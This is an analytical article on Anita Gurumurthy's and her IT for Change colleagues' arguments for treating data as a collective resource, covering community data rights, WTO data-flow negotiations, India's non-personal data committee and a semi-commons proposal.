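# Anita Gurumurthy on data justice and data as a collective resource

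## Why data is not oil: the starting point, to 2020

Anita Gurumurthy is a researcher and campaigner in Bengaluru, India, who studies the political economy of data, meaning who collects it, who profits from it, and what the people it describes can claim in return. She is a founding member and the executive director of IT for Change, a non-profit that does policy research and advocacy and runs a field centre for rural communities. She co-founded the Just Net Coalition, an international network of campaigners on digital issues. She also advises a United Nations group on technology, according to Loughborough University London's *Anita Gurumurthy*. She wrote much of her work on data with two colleagues at IT for Change, Parminder Jeet Singh and Nandini Chami, so most of the position is equally theirs.

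The three argue that data gets its economic value from groups rather than individuals, and that the law should treat it as a shared resource, with rights for communities as well as individuals. Gurumurthy expressed an early, informal version of this view when she objected to the slogan "data is the new oil".

### Data, property and commons

Personal data is information that relates to a person or could identify one, such as a name, a face or a record of someone's journeys. Non-personal data identifies no individual, either because it never did (rainfall, road conditions) or because someone has anonymised it. Privacy law covers only personal data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a model for laws elsewhere, gives a person rights against the data holder, the company or public body that has collected the data and controls access to it. She can see her data, correct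 it or move it to a rival service, but she cannot claim any part of the gain once the holder has anonymised her record and pooled it with many others. *Data Justice Policy Brief* (Gilwald, Howson and colleagues, 2022), which Gurumurthy and Singh co-wrote, notes that such pools may be worth more to a platform than the personal data that the law protects.

Most of the value of data comes from pooling, or aggregation. A company learns almost nothing from one taxi trip, but with a year of trips across a city it can work out where demand will rise on a wet Friday evening and set its prices accordingly. Gurumurthy and her co-authors call the patterns, predictions and models that companies derive in this way "digital intelligence".

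Data is also what economists call a non-rival good, meaning that one party's use leaves it available to others, as with a weather record but not a sandwich. People can still be excluded from data, for example by a password, so Gilwald and colleagues class it as an impure public good. On their account, regulating data means deciding how much exclusion to allow. Privacy rules restrict access, while rules on open data or data sharing widen it.

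Property gives one owner the power to exclude everyone else. A commons is a shared resource with rules on who may use it, how, and for whose benefit. Enclosure turns a shared resource into one that a private party controls and can withhold. The word comes from the fencing of common land. Gurumurthy and her co-authors apply it to platforms that gather data and deny others access to it, often without clear legal title.

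### Two wrongs, and a term she seldom uses

Data justice concerns who is harmed, represented and enriched by the collection and use of data. Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero (2022), in *Data justice*, describe it as a framework that centres on social justice and extends beyond digital rights. Gurumurthy and Chami (2021), in *Governing the abstract object of data*, name two wrongs that an ungoverned data economy produces. Misrecognition is exclusion and harm based on identity. A standard example is a face-recognition system that fails to recognise black women because it learned from too few pictures of them. Maldistribution is the unfair division of access and benefits, as when a ride-hailing company profits from its drivers' records while the drivers cannot take their own ratings to a competitor.

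The two problems are worth distinguishing because fixing one can make the other worse. A company could fix its face-recognition system by collecting many more images of black women's faces, but it would then own a more valuable product, and those women would have received nothing for contributing to it.

"Data justice" is not really Gurumurthy's own phrase. In the interview with the oil remark, she speaks instead of "social justice and equity". The phrase is also absent from *The Intelligent Corporation*, her 2020 essay with Chami for the Transnational Institute, a research and advocacy body, and in their 2021 text they write of "distributive integrity". Her CV from early 2021, IT for Change's *Anita Gurumurthy*, contains "digital justice" four times and "data justice" once, in the name of a Cardiff University conference where she gave a keynote in May 2018. The term becomes frequent only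 in 2022, in the policy brief and in a companion piece, Singh and Gurumurthy (2022), in *A Primer on Data and Economic Justice*. Both belong to Data Justice, a project of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. Even there, Singh and Gurumurthy adapt the idea to the narrower field of economic justice, and the wrong that concerns Gurumurthy most is maldistribution.

### The oil remark

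The remark comes from *Between big data and big brother*, a podcast episode that two journalists from the South Asian magazine Himal Southasian recorded with Gurumurthy in Colombo. The magazine dates the episode to February 2020 in its notes to a later episode, but the conversation probably took place in 2019. Gurumurthy mentions a recent ordinance that let banks use Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number, and the government issued that ordinance in March 2019. An interviewer also calls political advertising on Facebook topical, which fits the end of that year. Himal Southasian has not edited the transcript and asks readers to listen to the recording before quoting it, so the exact wording may be unreliable.

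Asked how data could be a public good, Gurumurthy answers that data in itself is not the villain, and that it is an unusual kind of resource: "it's not oil, it's really not uranium, it's something else." She does not explain the comparisons, but oil presumably stands for wealth that belongs to whoever drills first, and uranium for a substance so dangerous that the main task is to contain it. Neither comparison allows for the "normative anchor" she asks for next, meaning a public purpose that determines what data is for.

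She gives the example of small farmers. Much of the data that would help them already exists in old collections on weather, soil and seeds, and their farms could add real-time readings. She wants the state to intervene so that public universities and farming communities can use all of it together. She calls this public data and would extend the same approach to artificial intelligence.

The interviewers raise a worry about giving this job to the state, since governments in the region have spied on their critics. Gurumurthy agrees and calls it the worst of paradoxes to have big tech on one side and big brother on the other. Earlier in the conversation, she warned that a central database tied to a digital identity number lets a government act as a police state. She proposes a system of data ombudsmanship, roughly as independent of the government as a judiciary, that would govern data as an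 economic resource alongside ordinary privacy law. She does not say who would appoint the ombudsman or what the office could compel a company or a ministry to do, so it is hard to tell whether it would restrain the state or just add another agency to it.

### How well the objection holds

Scholars were scrutinizing the slogan at the time. *Data as oil, infrastructure or asset?* (2019) examined what each metaphor clarifies and hides, particularly about ownership. Gurumurthy gives no such analysis in the interview, but her later work with Singh provides most of what is needed to defend the remark.

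Oil usually has an owner because only one person can burn a given barrel, so somebody has to decide who gets it. That reason does not apply to a rainfall record, which is non-rival because any number of people can read it without using it up. Sharing data may still deprive its holder of an advantage. A merchant who alone knows which product is about to sell well can profit from knowing it, but loses that advantage once every merchant knows. Data holders can therefore be expected to resist sharing, even though they keep their own copy.

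Oil also lay in the ground before anyone drilled for it, whereas records of a city's taxi trips do not exist until people take taxis. Singh and Gurumurthy emphasise this difference in their 2022 primer. They write that social data would not exist without the group concerned, and that it is "commonly produced and therefore should be commonly owned". This inference needs more support than they give it, because whoever built the app and paid for the servers also helped to produce the data. The argument also does not cover all of Gurumurthy's own farming example. Farmers' social life does not produce the weather, so a claim to rainfall data has to rest on something else, perhaps on who depends on it.

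For the later argument, the most important difference between oil and data is how much a single unit is worth. A barrel of oil has value by itself, but Singh and Gurumurthy (2021) observe in *Economic Governance of Data* that one person's data adds almost no value to a large anonymised pool, because the greatest value lies in patterns across the whole. They therefore think individual data rights cannot cover this value and a community right is necessary.

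The objection mostly stands, but Gurumurthy still talks as if data were rather like oil. In the same interview she calls data a "resource" throughout, warns against "data extractivism", and says that extracting data and extracting natural resources are two sides of one coin. In *The Intelligent Corporation* she and Chami compare taking data from everyday social exchanges to the earlier seizure of natural resources, and count data, like land, as a factor of production. The 2022 primer cites collective royalties on minerals as a precedent for collective rights in data.

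These can be reconciled, although she does not do so in the interview. She rejects the idea that data is itself like oil, a finite substance that lies waiting for an owner and sells by the unit. But she keeps the comparison for what companies do, which is to take something of value from a place and carry off the gain. Part of the link is also literal, since she expects data extraction to drive "hyper consumption" and ecological damage. The 2020 essay gives the example of Chinese food delivery, where packaging waste rose from 0.2 million tonnes in 2015 to 1.5 million in 2017. These figures are good evidence of the growth in takeaway waste, but they do not show how much of it is due to data rather than to cheap couriers and smartphones.

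Keeping the word "extraction" from the oil comparison has a drawback. It suggests that the community ends up with less data, but copying data does not deplete it. If people lose something, it must be a share of the gain, bargaining power, or control over their own affairs.

### From data to dependence

In the 2020 essay, Gurumurthy and Chami largely try to define that loss for the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. They start with the platform, which sits between buyers, sellers, drivers and advertisers and alone has records of every transaction. It derives digital intelligence from these records and uses it to improve matching and pricing. That attracts more users, who generate more records. They call the resulting lead an "intelligence premium", by analogy with the reward that once went to the first firm to bring out an invention.

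The lead then brings control of the value chain, the sequence of steps from raw material to final sale, in which some steps earn far more than others. Singh and Gurumurthy write that Amazon studies sales on its marketplace and undercuts the merchants there with its own versions of popular goods. Uber's routing software makes a local taxi driver's knowledge of the neighbourhood worthless. Their general rule is that whoever holds the most valuable data in a sector will lead its value chains.

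Platforms collect data worldwide, but the gains are concentrated in the United States and China, where most of the large platforms have their headquarters. Other countries supply data and buy back services, and occupy the low-value parts of the digital economy. Gurumurthy and Chami cite United Nations figures from 2019 showing that American and Chinese firms accounted for 90 per cent of the market value of the world's 70 largest digital platforms, while firms from Africa and Latin America together accounted for 1 per cent. Governments can become dependent too. In 2012 South Africa's social security agency hired a payments company to distribute welfare. The company used its access to recipients' bank details to deduct money for loans and other products sold by its sister firms. When the state considered punishing it, the company threatened to leave with the entire database.

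The South African case is the strongest evidence in the essay because it shows control of data turning directly into power over a state. The market-value figures are weaker evidence. They show concentration, but share prices reflect investors' hopes, and the gap between California and Nairobi also has to do with capital, skills and the size of home markets. An argument about nations also does not help people much when they lose control of their data to a company in their own country. Digifarm, one of the essay's examples, is a pilot that gathers data on the farming and credit habits of Kenyan smallholders in order to sell them financial services. The firm behind it is Safaricom, Kenya's leading telephone company, though Vodafone launched it. In the Himal interview, Gurumurthy names Indian financial technology firms among the interests that want access to Aadhaar data.

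Gurumurthy and Chami open the essay with the East India Company, the English trading corporation that came to rule much of India, which they say "set the trend for corporate resource extraction". Later they call the platforms' conduct neo-colonial, with American and Chinese firms in place of European ones. The parallel fits the trading pattern, in which a private company sets the terms and the colony supplies the input, but it fits poorly with how the input is obtained. The Company had an army and collected taxes, while platforms mostly get their data by offering services that people want. Gurumurthy and Chami would reply that participation stops being a choice once a platform has become the market, which is plausible for a merchant on Amazon but less so for a customer ordering lunch.

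As a remedy, they endorse the Digital Justice Manifesto, which the Just Net Coalition released in November 2019. It calls for economic rights in data, for running critical platforms as public utilities, and for rules from local to global level that protect local economies. They also complain that no binding international rules govern data flows across borders. Governments already disagreed about what such rules should say.

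### "Free flow of data" at the World Trade Organization

In July 2016 the United States proposed new e-commerce rules at the World Trade Organization (WTO), centred on the free flow of data across borders. Singh and Gurumurthy take free flow to mean that "whoever collects data globally retains it, and its entire value". Strictly, a free-flow rule stops governments from blocking transfers and does not assign ownership, but they are describing its effect. A country that cannot keep data at home, or set conditions on its leaving, has little to bargain with for a share of its value. They saw the proposal as a way to prevent national regulation before poorer countries had worked out what regulation they wanted, and reported that India and South Africa were resisting it while the European Union supported the United States.

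Supporters of free data flows have a serious case, because firms in small countries also rely on foreign cloud services and customers, and barriers to data raise those firms' costs. On Gurumurthy's own side, Gilwald and colleagues warn that rules to keep data within a country can serve protectionism, or give a state more control over its citizens without benefiting them.

The WTO did not adopt the proposal. In December 2017 a group of members opened separate talks, which initially covered data flows (Digital Watch, *The WTO Joint Initiative on e-commerce*). India and South Africa stayed out and pressed their concerns in the older forum open to all members. *Electronic Commerce and the World Trade Organization* (Jose and Kaukab, 2025) reports that they made the "digital divide" central to discussion there. By July 2024 the negotiating group had dropped its provisions on data flows, local data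 storage requirements and source code, which the technology industry association CCIA (2024) regretted. The United States still declined to join the reduced text.

On 28 March 2026, at a ministerial conference in Cameroon, 66 members adopted interim arrangements to bring that agreement into force among themselves once 45 have ratified it. They hope this will happen by mid-2027 (MLex, 2026). The summary in *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, 2026) covers electronic signatures, consumer protection, privacy law and a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, but includes no rule on the free flow of data. A separate promise by all WTO members not to charge such duties, dating from 1998, lapsed at the end of March 2026. India and South Africa had wanted to end it, but an American-led group has since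 renewed it among its own members (Kanth, 2026, in *WTO*).

This was hardly a victory for Gurumurthy's position. Negotiators dropped the free-flow rule from talks that its main opponents had not joined. The rule may return, since the agreement allows later negotiation on omitted subjects, and National Board of Trade Sweden's *Important but modest success as WTO e-commerce negotiations are finalised* urges such negotiation. The United States has also written the same template into other trade treaties, as Singh and Gurumurthy pointed out in 2021. Where no rule exists, the company that collects the data still keeps it. Governments outside those treaties are free to change that, but they would need a legal basis for a community to claim data that a company already holds.

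## A community's right to its data, 2021

Singh and Gurumurthy tried to supply that legal basis in *Economic Governance of Data*, which they circulated as a discussion draft in January 2021. IT for Change published it as a working paper the next month, and it later went up on the research repository SSRN. The draft is unfinished, with many footnotes that read only "cite", but it sets out the argument at length. Singh and Vipra (2019) had already made the central claim in *Economic Rights Over Data*, arguing that cities, villages and groups of workers or traders should hold economic rights to data collectively.

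### What individual rights miss

Portability is the only right in privacy law with much economic use. It lets people move their data to a rival service but does not cover the pooled data. Uber drivers have tried to use their GDPR rights for economic ends, without much success. A small trader on Amazon may not have these rights at all, because the GDPR protects human beings and the trader may be a company.

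Another idea is to let people sell their data. California's governor proposed a "data dividend" in 2019, and Japan has certified "information banks" through which people can earn money from their data. Singh and Gurumurthy expect little from this. Some buyers want data to better serve the person selling it, as when a customer tells a shop assistant what kind of washing machine she needs. If the shop paid her for that information, it would add the payment to the price of the machine. Other buyers want data for a large anonymised pool, and would pay almost nothing for a single record.

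Their more important objection is that a sale can harm people who are not party to it. The seller notices no loss, but the buyer learns something about everyone like her. They give no figures, but an invented example shows how this works. Suppose a city has 1,000 ride-hailing drivers, and a company offers each of them 100 rupees for her trip data. Each sale helps the company work out the lowest pay that drivers will accept, which costs every driver in the city 1 rupee. Selling therefore leaves a driver 99 rupees better off, whatever the others do, but it also costs the other drivers 999 rupees in total. If all 1,000 drivers sell, each gains 100 rupees and loses 1,000. A driver who refused while the rest sold would still lose 999 rupees and would receive nothing.

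Giving drivers more personal choice cannot solve this problem, because each driver is already making the best choice for herself. A cooperative that bargained for all 1,000 drivers could refuse, or demand at least 1,000 rupees per driver.

The example makes the cooperative look more effective than it might be, because it assumes that the damage rises evenly with each sale. A company can often learn a pattern from a sample. If 200 drivers' trips were enough, the other 800 could all refuse and still lose. This strengthens the case for a right over the pooled data itself, not just permission to organise. But such a right also has to bind the driver who needed the 100 rupees. Singh and Gurumurthy want the collective right to sit "over the top of, and not at the expense of" individual rights. Here that would probably mean leaving her free to sell but restricting what the buyer may do with the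 pool.

### A primary right that is not exclusive

Singh and Gurumurthy propose that the primary economic right to data should belong to whoever the data describes, whether a person, a small business or, for aggregated data, the group collectively. They call a group's aggregated data "community data", and include in it data about things associated with the community, such as its roads. The community could stop harmful uses of this data and give public services or its own businesses preferential access to it.

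Calling the community's right "primary" means that the community decides when two uses conflict. The right is not exclusive, because several parties can have a legitimate stake in the same data and full ownership could paralyse everyone who works with it. Companies that collect data would keep a usufruct, a right to use a resource and benefit from it without destroying it. The European Union's experience gives some support for avoiding exclusive property. It created a special property right in databases in the 1990s, and the European Commission's own review in 2005 found no proven effect on database production. A later proposal to give a right to the owners of data-generating machines seems to have been shelved by the time of the draft.

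The main example is a data cooperative of Uber drivers in one city. Two EU bills from late 2020 each contained half of what the drivers would need. The draft Data Governance Act allowed people to form data cooperatives, but did not oblige a platform to deal with them. The draft Digital Markets Act gave businesses that depend on a platform free, real-time access to data from their activity, including aggregated data. Singh and Gurumurthy infer that this right of access must be collective, since no single driver can claim everybody's records. With both rights, the drivers could demand their pooled data and control how Uber uses it, and so "practically come to co-own" the business.

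That last step goes too far. The drivers could learn from a copy of the data how Uber sets their pay, which would help them negotiate, but they would need a veto to control what Uber does with its own copy. A veto broad enough to amount to co-ownership is hard to reconcile with the promise that collectors may go on using the data they collect. The right to stop harmful uses might justify a narrower veto, perhaps over pay-setting, but the draft does not specify how much harm would be enough.

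### Forests, water and genes

Lawmakers have long given communities rights over resources that no member owns individually, and Singh and Gurumurthy use these laws as precedents for a community's right to its data. India's Forest Rights Act of 2006 lets communities use forest resources and help govern them. A framework law for water, proposed to the Indian parliament in 2015, would have made the state a trustee of water for the people, even where it delegated the work to a private agency.

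For traditional knowledge, such as herbal medicine, they cite a 2008 policy of the Indian state of Kerala, which put this knowledge in a "knowledge commons" rather than the public domain. Anyone could use it for free for non-commercial purposes if they credited the source and returned any improvement to the commons, but commercial users had to negotiate. The Nagoya Protocol, an international agreement, requires those who want to use genetic resources from a country's plants or animals to obtain prior informed consent and share the benefits.

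From these they draw five principles:

1. A community has a right over resources collectively associated with it.
2. Others need its prior informed consent to use them.
3. It receives a share of the benefits.
4. Open records of the resources prevent misuse and make legitimate access easier.
5. The community takes part in governing them.

The precedents show that collective rights can work in law and can coexist with private claims. They are weaker evidence that data should be subject to such rights. The water proposal, for example, said that water in its natural state could not be owned by "the state, communities or persons", so it supports trusteeship better than it supports a community's prior claim.

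The closest link to data is a dispute under the Nagoya Protocol over the genetic sequences of plants and animals. Countries of the Global South say a sequence is a use of the resource, so consent and benefit sharing apply. Northern governments reply that the underlying treaty covers material, not information. Singh and Gurumurthy find it odd that a community might have rights to data about its plants but none to data about its people. The point is fair, but it relies on a dispute that was still unsettled when they wrote.

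### India's expert committee

The draft also relies heavily on an Indian government committee that included Singh. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) appointed the eight members in September 2019 to advise on non-personal data, under Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of the software company Infosys. MeitY's *Report by the Committee of Experts on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework* (2020) lists Singh as a member, but not Gurumurthy, and DSCI's *Member Consultation*, an industry briefing, confirms his membership. The January draft of their paper does not mention it. A footnote about the committee reads only "cite, and disclaim", presumably a reminder to do so.

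According to the draft, the committee recognised the same five principles. This agreement is not independent support, because the two texts state the principles in nearly the same words and share whole sentences on genetic resources and mineral trusts.

The committee published a first version in July 2020, received more than 1,500 responses and finished a revision in December. The revision centres on High Value Datasets, pools of non-personal data that benefit the public. A trustee, which may be a government body or a non-profit, proposes a dataset to a new Non-Personal Data Authority and shows that enough community bodies support it. The trustee then asks every major data holder for particular fields. For a study of city traffic, it might ask ride-hailing companies for the start time, end time and location of each trip. The Authority rules on any refusal. Organisations registered in India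 can apply to use the dataset for a nominal charge, but individuals cannot.

The five principles look rather different once the committee has applied them:

| Principle | In the committee's scheme |
|---|---|
| Community right | Communities can claim rights over non-personal data |
| Prior informed consent | No community consent; individuals may opt out of having their data anonymised |
| Benefit sharing | A community can seek data about itself through a trustee |
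| Transparency | Large data businesses register and disclose which fields they collect |
| Participation | Trustees govern the data on the community's behalf |

Singh and Gurumurthy point out that the principles the committee applies omit consent, and suggest that it wanted to keep the regulatory burden light. The change to benefit sharing is at least as important. Under the Nagoya Protocol, the user of a resource gives something back to the community, whereas the committee's scheme gives data to the community's trustee and lets any registered organisation apply to profit from it. The committee worried that large foreign-controlled firms registered in India might make disproportionate use of the data.

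Private companies would also keep the data they infer, which is the most valuable part because it makes up most of what Singh and Gurumurthy call digital intelligence. Domestic competitors could build their own digital intelligence from the shared records. This would serve the aim of supporting national industry, but it would not directly benefit the people in the records.

The scheme would also do little for the Uber drivers. Singh and Gurumurthy concede that the committee did not address businesses that depend on platforms. One of the committee's examples is a skills register of all India's IT professionals, with NASSCOM, the IT industry's trade association, as a possible trustee. NASSCOM's president was on the committee. A body that represents employers would then look after data about their workers, which is nearly the reverse of a drivers' cooperative.

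### Trade secrets and duplicated collection

Companies objected at once. Kalra (2020) reported for Reuters that the first version had jolted Amazon, Facebook and Google. In a draft letter quoted by Business Recorder, the US-India Business Council called forced sharing "tantamount to confiscation of investors' assets". Burman (2020), in *Regulations Proposed by Draft Report on Non-Personal Data Need a Relook*, warned of a "licence-permit raj" for data, a reference to the permit system that once governed Indian business. The committee made some concessions. It described registration as a one-off disclosure, not a licence, and, as the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth noted, effectively removed the duty to share data with other companies for economic purposes.

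Singh and Gurumurthy respond that trade secret protection applies between particular parties, such as a firm and its employee, so it cannot override a law that requires sharing. They add that information must be hard to obtain to count as secret. The World Trade Organization's rules exclude whatever is "readily accessible" to people in the trade, which Singh and Gurumurthy interpret using the American phrase "readily ascertainable". Anyone can record the traffic on a public road. Companies often say that rivals are welcome to collect such data themselves, and if that is true, the data can hardly be secret.

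They argue that it would be wasteful for rival companies to each collect the same data. Economists call a facility a natural monopoly when it makes no sense for each competitor to build its own. This is why a district usually has one electricity supplier. Ten companies measuring the same road are like ten sets of power lines, and since data is non-rival, one set of measurements could serve them all.

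The two arguments are in tension. Singh and Gurumurthy argue that the data is no secret because others could easily gather it, but also that sharing is necessary because the gap between an established firm and a start-up becomes "almost impossible to bridge". Both can be true of different data, since traffic on one road is easy to observe but a year of trips across a whole city is not. But companies want to protect the compilation, and MeitY's committee conceded that a secret compilation may qualify as a trade secret. It doubted, however, that this would stop the state from acquiring the data.

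The natural-monopoly argument is the better of the two, and it does not depend on the claim about secrecy. A legislature can require a monopolist to give access and set the price. Singh and Gurumurthy would reimburse companies for special investments in collection, such as weather stations. The committee would pay only for processing, which gives investors in such equipment more reason to complain. But governments regulate power lines because duplicating them is wasteful, not because the households they serve have a prior right to them. The argument therefore supports compulsory access but does not establish the community right that Singh and Gurumurthy want.

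Sharing might not produce much competition either. In *Comments on the Report on the Non-Personal Data Governance Framework*, written for the Centre for Internet and Society, a research organisation in Bengaluru, Nair, Bedi and Sinha (2021) argued that open data would not offset network effects. Passengers and drivers use the app where they can find each other, so a rival with the same traffic data would still have neither. Nair, Bedi and Sinha preferred to regulate the platforms as public utilities. They also feared that companies would go on collecting as much data as possible, because it would still be profitable. Gurumurthy's paper has no good answer to this worry, because its data pools depend on continuous collection.

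### Keeping the state at arm's length

Singh and Gurumurthy reject eminent domain, a government's power to acquire private property for compensation, as the basis for sharing data. They argue that most of the data is nobody's private property and that acquisition would give the state complete control of it. They fear a "data authoritarian state", since even non-personal data can reveal a great deal about groups in real time.

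They rely instead on the doctrine of public trust, under which the state holds a resource on the people's behalf and must answer to them for its use. They also invoke subsidiarity, the rule that a higher level of government should not do what a lower one can. A district or a hospital would keep its own health data within a linked national system, instead of sending everything to Delhi.

These constraints are sensible, but the committee's design contains few of them. It allowed ministries to act as trustees, such as the Ministry of Health for data on diabetes. Rathi, Nair and colleagues, also at the Centre for Internet and Society, had objected in September 2020 that a government body could in effect appoint itself trustee. The revised version added tests for choosing a trustee but kept ministries eligible. It also recognised a "sovereign purpose", covering national security, crime mapping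 and pandemics, for which the Authority would not review requests. Access Now (2021), an international digital rights group, asked who would review them instead.

Access Now also wanted a working personal data law first, because anonymised records do not reliably stay anonymous. It cited research in which 15 demographic attributes were enough to re-identify 99.98 per cent of people in anonymised datasets. A community trustee does not prevent re-identification, and pooling data from several companies could make it easier. In *Comments on the Report by the Committee of Experts on Non-Personal Data*, Bailey, Parsheera and Sane (2021) also warned of more surveillance and asked for more decentralised governance.

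So the reply on state control is sound in principle but fails as a defence of the committee. Singh and Gurumurthy come close to admitting this in their endnote, where they say that the scheme lacks adequate guidelines on checks and balances, and that both trustees and governments might abuse their power. They call this a matter of "institutional depth, balance and maturity", which is true but leaves the most difficult part for later.

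### Who is the community?

The committee defined a community as people "bound by common interests and purposes" who interact socially or economically, possibly only online. This is a far looser definition than one based on a forest village, which has members and a boundary. Nair and colleagues objected that it treats a community as a single body with one interest and ignores inequality within it. Rathi and colleagues pointed out that data analysis also creates new groups, whose members may not know they belong to them. For example, people whom an algorithm has marked as willing to pay more for a late-night ride have no association or meeting place, and cannot appoint a trustee.

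Singh and Gurumurthy accept that community boundaries are vague and overlap. They argue that most services outside the purely virtual world have recognisable users in a recognisable place, such as the farmers of a region or the parents at a school. Where no specific group exists, the city or neighbourhood can serve as the community through its representative bodies. Where neither works, they invoke legal fiction, in which a court accepts something as true for legal purposes even if it is unproven or false. A regulator could treat a group as the community for a given dataset, and Singh and Gurumurthy would judge that fiction by whether it produces a workable system of sharing.

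This is a reasonable way to decide who may file a complaint or run a database. It works for soil data in a farming district, where most people want roughly the same thing from the data, but it works badly where people want different things. In the invented example, the 1,000 drivers lose when the company learns to pay them less, but their passengers may gain if fares fall. A trustee for the drivers should block that use of the data, while a trustee for the whole city could allow it in good faith. Because the result depends on which group the regulator picks as the community, the regulator cannot justify that choice by pointing to a good result.

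Some sympathetic readers, including Nigam in *Exploring community data rights over non-personal data*, thought the idea of community rights was worth keeping despite the flaws in the committee's report. Gurumurthy and Chami (2021), in *Socializing Data Value*, called for a collectivist approach but judged that the existing attempts "do not make the cut".

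## The semi-commons proposal, 2021 to 2022

Gurumurthy and Chami found several approaches inadequate, including one close to the approach Gurumurthy had used with Singh a few months earlier. In a two-page summary from June 2021, they agree that village traditions of sharing forests or pasture may be "a useful normative compass" for dividing the value of data fairly. But they write that nobody can replicate these models for data, which is intangible and "spawns multiple communities".

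A forest village has known members, but a taxi ride produces data about a driver, a passenger, two neighbourhoods and a road. Each belongs to a different group, and it is unclear which group should set the rules for the data or whom it could exclude.

In January, Singh and Gurumurthy had taken their five principles from laws on forests, water and genetic resources. The June summary keeps the moral lesson of those laws but corrects the legal design. In the January version, a community held the primary right, so someone had to identify the community before the right could take effect. In the June version, the law gives access directly to individuals, public agencies and firms, and a request can go ahead before anyone settles the community's boundaries. The other changes are refinements, since the January draft had already said that the community's right was not exclusive and that collectors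 could keep using their data.

Gurumurthy does not call this a correction, and she did not drop the older view. Her 2022 primer with Singh still cites mineral royalties as a precedent. The question of who speaks for the community also came up again. *Forging a Social Contract for Data*, a newspaper article by Gurumurthy and Chami from March 2022, describes data as a commons that belongs to all citizens, with the government as trustee. This defines the community as the nation, but it gives the state a role that Gurumurthy had long been wary of.

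The legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova had identified a similar problem at a roundtable that IT for Change held in May 2021. According to Korjan and Narayan's report on it, she said that many writers claim data should be held in common and then borrow rules from Elinor Ostrom, the political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. Ostrom's rules are for resources that run out as people use them, but data does not run out.

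### Open fields and layers of data

The term "semi-commons" comes from property theory. *Semicommon Property Rights and Scattering in the Open Fields* (Smith, 2000) uses it for property that mixes private and common rights when both are important and affect each other. Its main example is the medieval open field, where peasants owned scattered strips for growing grain but grazed their animals together over the whole field. Owning the grain gave each family a reason to farm well, and grazing worked best on a large scale.

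Smith also saw that the mixture gives people a reason to game it. A peasant in charge of the flock might, for example, keep it overnight on his own land for the manure. Scattering everyone's strips among the neighbours' made this harder. In *Revisiting the Information Semicommons*, Heverly (2019) looks back on his 2003 attempt to extend the semi-commons idea from land to information. Gurumurthy and Chami use the idea to describe a regime in which data holders may use what they collect but may not exclude all others.

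The scattered strips of the open fields discouraged strategic behaviour. Data has no equivalent, so a regulator would have to impose that discipline. A data holder keeps all the data on its own servers and could hand over records late, in an awkward format or without the most useful columns. Bertacchini, De Mot and Depoorter use a formal model in *Never Two Without Three* to show that strategic behaviour can do more harm in a semi-commons than in an ordinary commons.

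Gurumurthy and Chami (2021) set out the full proposal in *Governing the Resource of Data*, the 23rd working paper of the Data Governance Network, a group of researchers on Indian data policy. The proposal divides data into three layers. Cherian explains them in *Who should govern our data?*, written for readers of The Hindu, an Indian newspaper. The physical layer is the infrastructure that collects and carries data, the syntactic layer is the machine-readable dataset, and the semantic layer is the information encoded in it. For a smart electricity meter, the physical layer includes the meter and the server, the syntactic layer is a table of times and kilowatts, and the semantic layer includes the fact that the household uses most of its power at seven in the evening.

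Gurumurthy and Chami argue that possessing the first two layers should give no exclusive right to the third. The company built the meter and compiled the table, but it did not create the facts they record about the household's evening. Copyright law, similarly, can protect how someone selects and arranges facts, but not the facts themselves. Outsiders can reach these facts only through the table, so the law has to give them access to the table as well.

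This argument defeats any claim to own the information, but a company can still claim that it doesn't have to share it. Nobody owns the facts in a diary, yet the diarist need not show it to anyone. Gurumurthy and Chami therefore need a positive reason to require sharing, such as the public benefit of wider use or the contribution of the people the data is about. They offer both, and the distinction between layers is useful mainly because it first rules out the property claim.

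### Who could obtain a household's energy data

The proposal gives data holders, whether private, public or charitable, a non-exclusive right to the "base layer", meaning the raw data they have collected. It gives others a conditional right to seek access to that data. The conditions depend on who is asking, what kind of data they want and what they want it for.

Cherian reports the paper's example of energy, temperature and motion sensors in the home. A manufacturer can combine their seemingly harmless readings with other data to build a profile of how a particular household lives. The table applies the entitlements to such a manufacturer. Its details about data holders come from Gurumurthy's later restatement in *Sharing the Benefits of Data* (2025), which she wrote for a United Nations working group.

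| Party | What it could obtain | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor manufacturer | Use of the readings it collects, and profit from what it infers | It must share the data, must not profile households, and must respect legal limits that keep the market fair |
| Household | Its personal data, and non-personal data | It must be a subject of the data |
| City energy department | Raw and aggregate non-personal data | A specific law must back the request, and the purpose must be a legitimate public function |
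| Rival firm | Raw and aggregate non-personal data | Anonymisation must be irreversible, and access must fit national economic and social policy |

The city gains most from this. It could plan its electricity network from readings it now has to buy or do without. The rival gains the chance to compete, although much depends on the conditions. Gurumurthy's restatement gives private firms access for "essential innovation", which could cover almost any new product or very few.

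The household gains least. It could see more data than it can under current privacy law, but these entitlements include no payment or share of the manufacturer's profit. Any benefit would be indirect, through better public planning or cheaper services. This is an odd result for a proposal meant to correct maldistribution, and it makes the rules on what happens to the profit more important.

### Why voluntary sharing falls short

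Data stewardship is a less forceful alternative, in which people or organisations pool their data and decide together who may use it, how, and for whose benefit. Its forms include data cooperatives and the European Union's planned "data altruism organisations", which would collect non-personal data for purposes of general interest.

Gurumurthy and Chami think stewardship is an improvement but cannot change the data economy by itself, because the companies with the most valuable data don't have to take part. Singh and Gurumurthy (2020), in *Data Sharing Requires a Data Commons Framework Law*, had pointed out a paradox in national AI strategies. Governments wanted companies to share data mainly to increase domestic competition, which gave the leading companies a good reason to refuse.

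At the 2021 roundtable, Chami added that even a well-run pool has to trade with the dominant platform, since it cannot rebuild the network that carries the data. Gurumurthy and Chami also suspect that big companies could use cooperatives to offload the cost of complying with regulation. Cherian reports the further objection that many countries in the Global South lack the infrastructure to run such pools.

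Paul-Olivier Dehaye, the founder of PersonalData.IO, told the roundtable that a non-profit called SharedStreets had arranged for Uber to give cities aggregate data on parked electric scooters. He said Uber played the cities off against one another and got the best terms for itself. This is one participant's account, but it shows why contracts between unequal parties may not help much. Dehaye also concluded that poorly drafted rules for compulsory sharing let the collector dictate the terms, a danger the semi-commons would face too.

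The paper's positive example is Barcelona, which joined Amsterdam in DECODE, an EU-funded project on giving citizens control of their data. The city put "data sovereignty" clauses in its public contracts, requiring suppliers to hand over the associated data in machine-readable form. Cryptographic tools were meant to let residents add their own data on terms they chose. Local companies and cooperatives could use the resulting city data commons.

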